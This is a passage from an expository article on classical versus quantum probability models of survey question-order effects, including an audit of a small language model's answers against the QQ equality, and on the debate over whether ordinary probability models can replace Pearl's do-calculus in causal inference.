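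Other researchers kept the assumption of consistency and changed the model. In *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019) represent each question by a quantum instrument, which gives the probability of each answer and the respondent's state of mind afterwards. With projections, the answer fixes the new state, whereas instruments let the modeller choose it more freely. The model can therefore produce both order effects and stable answers.

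In 2021 Ozawa and Khrennikov produced a version that satisfies the QQ equality as well. Tull and Ozawa point out that it is equivalent to a classical model without any randomness in the answers. Each respondent has an opinion of Clinton, an opinion of Gore, and one of three habits:

- the answer about one politician leaves the opinion of the other alone;
- the opinion of the other changes to match the answer;
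- the opinion of the other changes to the opposite of the answer.

In this model, people always state their current opinion. After answering the first question, some change their opinion on the second to match their answer, some change it to the opposite, and the rest leave it alone. The first group always gives the same answer to both questions, the second group never does, and the third does only if their opinions already agreed. The share of people who give the same answer to both questions therefore doesn't depend on the order of the questions, so the QQ equality holds. A repeated question gets the same answer because stating an opinion never changes it, and any adjustment to the other opinion has already been made.

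This model reproduces the Clinton–Gore tables with an error of 0.75%. It can also produce the rise in both answers that simple repetition could not, because somebody with the third habit who starts with a no to both questions will say no to whichever comes first and yes to whichever comes second. But the model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 kinds of respondent, and so 11 adjustable proportions to fit two tables with only six free numbers between them, which makes the close fit weak evidence. The QQ equality and the stable answers are stronger evidence, because they hold for any proportions.

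Quantum modellers also added memory to their models. In measurement models from 2025, the state covers both a person's beliefs and an environment the person interacts with. The environment can hold a record of recent answers, so one judgement can affect the next, and somebody who hears a question again can consult the record. This is a sensible repair, since people remember what they have just said. But Wang and Busemeyer objected that classical models with a memory can fit too many patterns, and the same objection applies to the quantum models unless modellers limit what the memory can do.

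### When answering changes the respondent

Tull and Ozawa's April 2026 paper compares classical and quantum models under one definition, in which a model has a set of possible states of mind, a starting state and an instrument for each question. The classical models in most of the earlier debate had instruments that leave the state unchanged.

Models in which answering a question leaves a person's state of mind unchanged cannot produce order effects. Suppose that a person in a certain state says yes to Clinton with probability 0.7 and yes to Gore with probability 0.9. The probability of two yeses is then 0.63 in either order. Averaging over people in different states does not produce an order effect either, because the order makes no difference in any state.

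A tiny change to the model is enough to bring back order effects. In a classical example with no randomness, the state is either "yes" or "no" and starts as "yes". The person answers each question by reporting the current state, but question B then reverses it. The person therefore says yes twice when asked A and then B, but yes and then no when asked B and then A.

Tull and Ozawa prove that essentially any data from sequences of questions have a classical model, as long as earlier answers do not depend on which questions come later. This condition is reasonable when participants do not know what is coming, and a poll with two questions in two orders satisfies it automatically. In the proof, a person's state of mind is the list of questions and answers so far, and each possible next answer has the probability that the data give it after that list.

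Three states are enough for two questions: "nothing asked yet", "has just said yes" and "has just said no". The table gives the probability of a yes in each state, calculated from the Clinton–Gore poll.

| Question | Nothing asked yet | Has just said yes | Has just said no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton | 53.5% | 73.9% | 10.5% |
| Gore | 76.2% | 91.6% | 38.0% |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path recovers the poll's results. For example, the probability of two yeses is 0.535 × 0.916 = 0.490 when the Clinton question comes first. With a longer memory, the model can also represent people sticking to their earlier answers.

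Order effects therefore rule out only those classical models in which answering a question leaves the person unchanged. They do not show that human judgement is non-classical. The earlier comparison allowed answering to change the quantum respondent's state, through projection, but not the classical respondent's.

Despite the theorem, a classical model can still be a poor explanation. The table above uses six numbers to fit six numbers, so it would have fitted the baseball poll equally well. Wang and Busemeyer's complaint that such models predict too little still applies. Their remaining argument is that a quantum model with projections is more economical, because it has a tighter structure and implies the QQ equality without any adjustment.

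Tull and Ozawa take this seriously but see two limits. First, they describe the equality as a partial absence of an order effect. It is informative only when there is also an order effect, and even then it suggests projections without requiring them. Second, the tightly structured quantum models fail when people repeat their answers. Tull and Ozawa suggest looking for a class of models between these and arbitrary instruments, and think the best explanation may be a classical theory in which measurement disturbs the state.

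### Evidence that could exclude classical models

Since a classical model can always include an influence of one answer on the next, Tull and Ozawa propose experiments on two judgements made in parallel. In one, participants would watch a video and answer one question about its sound, either "Is it loud?" or "Is it far away?", and one about its picture, either "Is it red?" or "Is it natural?"

Suppose each participant has a definite answer to all four questions before hearing any of them. If "loud" matches "red", "red" matches "far away", and "far away" matches "natural", then "loud" must match "natural". More generally, count 1 for each of the first three pairs that match, and subtract 1 if "loud" matches "natural". The result for any participant is 0 or 2, so the average lies between 0 and 2. This is a form of the Bell inequality, which physicists use to test pairs of entangled particles.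 The same limits hold if each answer is random, provided the sound and the picture are judged separately. Quantum models can reach 1 + √2, about 2.41.

A violation would count against classical models only if the probability that somebody calls the sound loud does not depend on which question they hear about the picture. There must also be good reason to think that separate parts of the mind make the two judgements, because if one can influence the other, a sequential classical model could again explain the result. To support quantum models in particular, the result must also stay within the quantum limit.

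These conditions are hard to meet. Earlier researchers reported Bell violations in the way people combine concepts, but Tull and Ozawa say that none of those data satisfied the condition of no influence between questions. If Dzhafarov and Kon are right that such influence is built into human behaviour, suitable data may never be found. Even a violation that met the conditions would not show that the brain uses quantum physics, since Tull and Ozawa cite work on how ordinary neurons could produce one.

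### The equality applied to a language model

Researchers increasingly use large language models in place of survey respondents, so Kang's July 2026 audit tested whether one such model, the small open-weight Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, satisfies the QQ equality. Of the 18 question pairs used, ten came from historical surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Kang asked the first question and read off the probabilities of the two permitted answers. He then inserted each answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it, and asked the second question. He multiplied the probabilities along each path to get a table of the four combinations of answers, then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order to get the second table. For the 13 older and renamed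 pairs, the answers were the letters A and B, and Kang ran every test twice, swapping the letters the second time.

Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the two matching rates differed by no more than 2 points. In a second round, he told the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, which was possible for eight pairs.

| | Direct questions | As a survey respondent |
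| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs tested | 18 | 8 |
| Equality satisfied | 5 | 2 |
| Equality violated | 13 | 6 |
| Saturated pairs | 17 | 7 |

The last row makes the others hard to interpret. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where he read off the probabilities. When Gallup finds that 50% of people trust Clinton, the figure reflects disagreement among people. A saturated model is more like a single person whose answers don't vary. If its answers are certain, the two answers either always match or never do, so the equality can only hold exactly or fail by the maximum of 100 points. When Kang changed the instructions, one pair went from nearly satisfying the equality to failing it by 100 points.

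The assignment of letters also affected the results. For one pair, mismatched answers were 56 points less common in the first order than in the second under one assignment, and 92 points more common when Kang swapped the letters. The average, +18, is far from both results. For four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed the verdict from satisfied to violated or the reverse.

Another pair satisfied the equality despite a large order effect. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 38.7% and no to both with probability 61.3%. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The equality held because the two answers matched every time in both orders, but Kang could infer nothing from this about how the model had produced them.

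Kang also applied the test based on couplings. No pair definitely failed it, although two were undecided in the first round and three in the second. All the technical checks passed, so the saturation was probably not a software fault. The audit covered only one small model, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and Kang draws no conclusion about whether language models are "quantum-like". He warns researchers to check that a model's probabilities are spread out enough before treating them as the opinions of a population.

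One remedy would be to combine several models or personas, as a survey combines many people. If each satisfied the equality, so would their average, provided the mixture was the same in both orders. But the average can also satisfy the equality when the individual models or personas do not. A persona with a difference of +50 points and another with −50 would average to zero, so Kang recommends reporting the separate results alongside the total.

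## The dispute over whether a larger probability model is enough, 2019 to 2026

Pearl has long argued that causal questions need notation that probability theory lacks. From 2019 on, several statisticians and machine-learning researchers replied that ordinary probability can answer them if the model includes every situation that the question compares. For example, to predict the effect of forcing a barometer's mercury down, one writes a joint distribution that covers days when nobody touches the barometer and days when somebody does. Dzhafarov and Kon's argument about the order of survey questions is similar, because they labeled each answer with its context.

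### Two graphs that share their parameters

Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde turned this idea into a recipe. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, start from a causal graph and build a larger model in four steps:

1. Draw the graph for the patients already observed.
2. Give each variable a parameter, which stands for the unknown probabilities of its values given its parents.
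3. Draw the graph again for a new patient whose treatment somebody will choose, leaving out the arrows into the treatment.
4. Use the same parameters in both graphs, except for the treatment's.

The result is one ordinary probability model. The records provide evidence about the parameters, and the parameters predict how the new patient will fare. The causal assumption, made in the fourth step, is that the intervention changes only how the patient comes to be treated.

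Lattimore and Rohde test the recipe on made-up data for 850 patients, where Z is a third factor with two values. The table gives the number of good outcomes.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All patients | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

This is Simpson's paradox again. As in the kidney stone example, the right choice depends on whether Z came before the treatment or resulted from it. Lattimore and Rohde compare their model's answers with those of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for replacing probabilities that contain "do" with ordinary ones.

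| Expected share of good outcomes | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z affects the treatment: do-calculus | 43.8% | 63.6% |
| Z affects the treatment: larger model | 43.9% | 63.0% |
| The treatment affects Z: do-calculus | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| The treatment affects Z: larger model | 55.5% | 53.9% |

The small differences arise because the larger model starts by treating all values of each parameter as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. They shrink as the data grow. Both methods recommend treatment 1 in the first case and treatment 0 in the second because the modeller drew a different graph for each case, although the data are identical.

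Cabreros and Storey (2019), in *Causal Models on Probability Spaces*, reach the same view from potential outcomes. They treat the outcomes a person would have with and without smoking as two more random variables on the same probability space, and conclude that classical probability is sufficient to describe causal models. In their example, half the population smokes, and three quarters of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers get lung cancer. They give three sets of potential outcomes that fit these figures. In the first, smoking affects nobody. In the second, it helps some people and harms as many others. In the third, it prevents more cancers than it causes. The cancer rate would be 5/8 if nobody smoked and 3/8 if everybody did. Probability theory can describe all three, but the observed figures cannot determine which is true.

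### Aspirin in two worlds

In their 2025 position paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the approach to a survey of people with headaches. The survey records how severe each headache was (Z), how much aspirin the person took (T) and how long the headache lasted (Y). They assume that

T = Zᵃ × noise

Y = Zᵇ / Tᶜ × noise

where a, b and c are positive. People with worse headaches take more aspirin and suffer for longer, while the aspirin itself shortens the headache.

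With the paper's illustrative values (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, c = 1, and only a little noise), people who take 10% more aspirin have headaches that last about 6% longer on average. Among people with equally severe headaches, those who take 10% more have headaches about 9% shorter. Anyone who used P(Y|T) to predict the effect of giving people a larger dose would therefore wrongly conclude that it prolongs headaches.

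To predict the effect correctly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second world in which somebody assigns the dose t\*. The severity and duration there are new random variables, Z\* and Y\*. They make three assumptions:

- headaches are as severe in the second world as in the first;
- the assigned dose does not depend on the severity;
- a given dose acts on a given headache in the same way in both worlds.

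The joint distribution is then the product

P(parameters) × P(survey | parameters) × P(Z\* | parameters) × P(Y\* | Z\*, t\*, parameters).

The survey provides evidence about the parameters, and averaging over Z\* gives the expected duration. This duration is proportional to 1/t\*ᶜ, so assigning everyone 10% more aspirin shortens headaches by about 9%. The calculation uses only the rules of probability, without "do". However, the survey cannot test the third assumption because nobody in it had an assigned dose.

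They handle counterfactual questions in a similar way. Suppose a friend took some aspirin before an exam, her headache lasted two hours, and we want to know whether a double dose would have ended it sooner. The two worlds must share her particular headache as well as the parameters, so Z is the same variable in both. The model gives a range of likely durations for the double dose.

One could also make the worlds share the noise in Y. With c = 1, the answer would then be exactly one hour. Sharing it makes sense if the noise stands for her weight or age, but less if it stands for small differences between tablets, since a different dose means different tablets. Pearl's structural models always share all the noise, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider too restrictive. The choice affects the answer, but the survey data cannot show which choice is right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a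 second formula in which the noise acts in the opposite direction at very low doses. It fits any survey equally well but implies different answers about the friend.

Other researchers have looked for counterfactuals that need no hidden noise. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses models whose mechanisms are random, and notes that these models lose this advantage when there is a hidden common cause.

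### Dawid's regime variable

The British statistician Philip Dawid developed a more compact method, which Lattimore and Rohde cite as related to their own. Dawid keeps one copy of the variables and adds a single variable that records the regime, meaning whether somebody set X or only observed it.

For the barometer, let F be "left alone" on ordinary days and "forced down" on days when somebody pushes the mercury down. Suppose a modeller believes that the mercury drives the storm, by a mechanism that works in the same way however the mercury came to fall. In symbols, this is

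P(S | L, F = left alone) = P(S | L, F = forced down).

S is independent of F given L. This expresses a claim about mechanisms as conditional independence, an ordinary concept in probability theory. If the mercury has no influence on storms, the modeller instead writes that S is independent of F, without conditioning on L.

Dawid treats the regime as a choice and gives it no probability, just as Dzhafarov and Kon do with the order of questions. But to see everything in one probability space, suppose that the station tosses a fair coin each morning and forces the mercury down after heads. There are then six outcomes:

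| Outcome | S independent of F given L | S independent of F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone: both | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Left alone: only L | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Left alone: only S | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Left alone: neither | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Forced down: storm | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Forced down: no storm | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The probability of a storm on a day when somebody forces the mercury down is now an ordinary conditional probability. It is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 in the first column and 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 in the second, the same values as those calculated from the causal graphs.

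Both columns satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, and their first four rows are the original barometer table with every number halved. Watching an untouched barometer for a century would fill in only those rows. The larger table does contain the answer about the intervention, but only because someone filled in the last two rows, using either an assumption about the atmosphere or the results of actually pushing the mercury down.

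### The causal hierarchy theorem

Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote Pearl's view that statistical analysis deals with static conditions, while causal analysis also predicts what happens when conditions change. They reply that statisticians have long studied changing conditions, for instance when they apply a model built from one population to another.

A theorem seems at first to support Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers:

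1. Seeing: how likely is recovery among patients who took the drug?
2. Doing: how likely would recovery be if everyone had to take it?
3. Imagining: would this patient, who took it and died, have lived without it?

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine the answers in the layers above.

One of their examples uses two hidden coins for each patient. In the first model, the first coin decides whether the patient takes the drug and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the drug has no effect. In the second model, patients take the drug when their coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads. Patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads would also recover if they took the drug, but their coins don't match, so they take it only if somebody makes them.

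| Coins | Takes the drug (second model) | Recovers | Would recover if made to take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

In both models, each combination of drug and recovery has probability 1/4, so the drug looks useless. Making everyone take it would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in the first model but raise it to 3/4 in the second.

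"Almost all" here means that a structural model picked at random, using any smooth distribution over such models, has probability 0 of being an exception. Exceptions do exist between the second and third layers. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, experiments that set X reveal the whole mechanism, so they also answer every counterfactual question. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every structural model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects.

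The theorem is compatible with the sufficiency view, because its first layer contains only the probabilities of the observed variables. A model that also has variables for an assigned dose contains second-layer information. Bareinboim and colleagues state as a corollary that answering a question in one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one, and the assumption that aspirin works the same way in both worlds is such knowledge. They also warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

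Their own definitions even fit the sufficiency view. A structural model has an ordinary probability distribution over its background factors, here the two coins. To find the effect of forcing the drug on everyone, one adds up the probabilities of the coin results that would then lead to recovery, which gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. The probabilities alone do not supply the last column of the table, so the modeller has to specify it.

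### Whether causal reasoning takes more computation

Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, who helped prove the theorem, also studied how hard causal reasoning is for a computer. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) compares formal languages for statements about ordinary probabilities with languages that also allow statements about the probabilities of what would happen under interventions. The computer's task is to decide whether any model makes a given list of statements true. It can then also check whether assumptions imply a conclusion, by testing whether the assumptions could hold while the conclusion is false.

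| What the statements may contain | Probabilities only | Interventions as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons of probabilities, or of sums of them | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Comparisons of conditional probabilities, or of sums and products | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. An ∃ℝ-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists believe that both kinds can take extremely long to solve in the worst case. Adding interventions does not move the task into a harder class.

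The proof translates causal statements into purely probabilistic ones by using outcomes that describe what every variable would do under every relevant intervention. For the barometer, one such outcome is "the mercury falls if left alone, and a storm hits whether the mercury is up or down". The probability of a storm after somebody forces the mercury down is then a sum of the probabilities of such outcomes. The translation must also satisfy laws that ordinary probability lacks, such as that if X affects Y, then Y does not affect X.

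Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a later version of this result to support their position, and it does show that probability theory can do the calculations. But Mossé and colleagues also prove that the causal languages can express more than purely probabilistic ones. For any model, there is another in which the same purely probabilistic statements are true but some causal statement has a different truth value. They distinguish the difficulty of a calculation from the strength of the assumptions behind it, and causal inference is harder because of its assumptions.

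In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), Lattimore and Rohde concede that a single large model is more cumbersome in practice than the other approach and takes more computation, unless one first simplifies it with the do-calculus. They describe the large model's advantage as mostly conceptual.

### Agreed assumptions, disputed names

Nobody in this dispute thinks that observational probabilities alone can reveal the effect of an intervention. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare three causal frameworks, starting from the premise that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of Pearl's best-known critics, agrees that data analysis cannot solve causal problems without substantive assumptions. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked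 proof that intervening differs from conditioning when only a common cause links two variables, as air pressure links the mercury and the storm. Advocates of larger models can accept this proof because it compares intervening with conditioning on an *observed* value.

The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Pearl calls the added assumptions causal, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues call them modelling assumptions, like those that every statistical analysis needs. They quote the machine-learning researcher Taco Cohen's joke that a causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network with the word "causal" in front. The graph and the probabilities can indeed be identical, but modellers use the word to indicate which predictions about interventions they are prepared to defend. In a twin model, they indicate this by describing Z\* and Y\* as belonging to a world with assigned doses, a meaning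 that the axioms of probability do not give the asterisk.

In a 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, a popular book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, Gelman doubts that the "do" operator makes sense as a general construct, so his objection is not only about wording. Yet he strongly agrees with their division of labour, in which qualitative models give the directions of the arrows and statistical models estimate the sizes of the effects.

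The dispute also raises the practical question of which notation prevents more mistakes. A causal graph can hide an assumption. The graph for the aspirin survey links every pair of variables, so reversing arrows without creating a loop gives other graphs that fit the data equally well but predict different effects. Someone who picked one for convenience and then applied "do" would be making a causal claim without noticing. With a twin model, the modeller has to state how the two worlds are related.

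But the modeller can state the relation wrongly. Aspirin works partly by lowering prostaglandin levels. If the modeller made both the dose and the prostaglandin level independent of everything else in the second world, aspirin would lose much of its effect there. Pearl's rule avoids this error because do(T=t) removes only the arrows into the dose.

Pearl's notation has also led to discoveries, such as the front-door rule. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that an unknown gene affects both smoking and cancer but not the tar directly. In made-up figures, half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Their cancer rates are:

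| | Tar | No tar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% |

Overall, 18% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get cancer, but the gene accounts for some of the difference. The rule gives the effect of smoking without any data on the gene. It first finds the effect of tar alone by averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers, which gives cancer rates of 16% with tar and 6% without. If everyone smoked, 80% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.80 × 16% + 0.20 × 6% = 14%. If nobody smoked, it would be 8%.

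Lattimore and Rohde get the same formula from their larger model, but only after finding a way to rewrite it so that the hidden variable drops out. They say it is still unclear how to do this systematically. The do-calculus is complete, so it can derive a formula whenever the graph alone makes the effect identifiable.

When the effect is not identifiable, the do-calculus gives no formula, but a Bayesian model still gives an answer. Lattimore and Rohde count this as an advantage, since rough knowledge may be better than none, but they warn that the answer will always depend on the initial assumptions. For the original barometer, the table shows only that the probability of a storm after somebody forces the mercury down is between 0.24 and 0.94. A forecaster who considers every value in that range equally likely will predict 0.59, and more days of watching the untouched barometer will not change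 this prediction.
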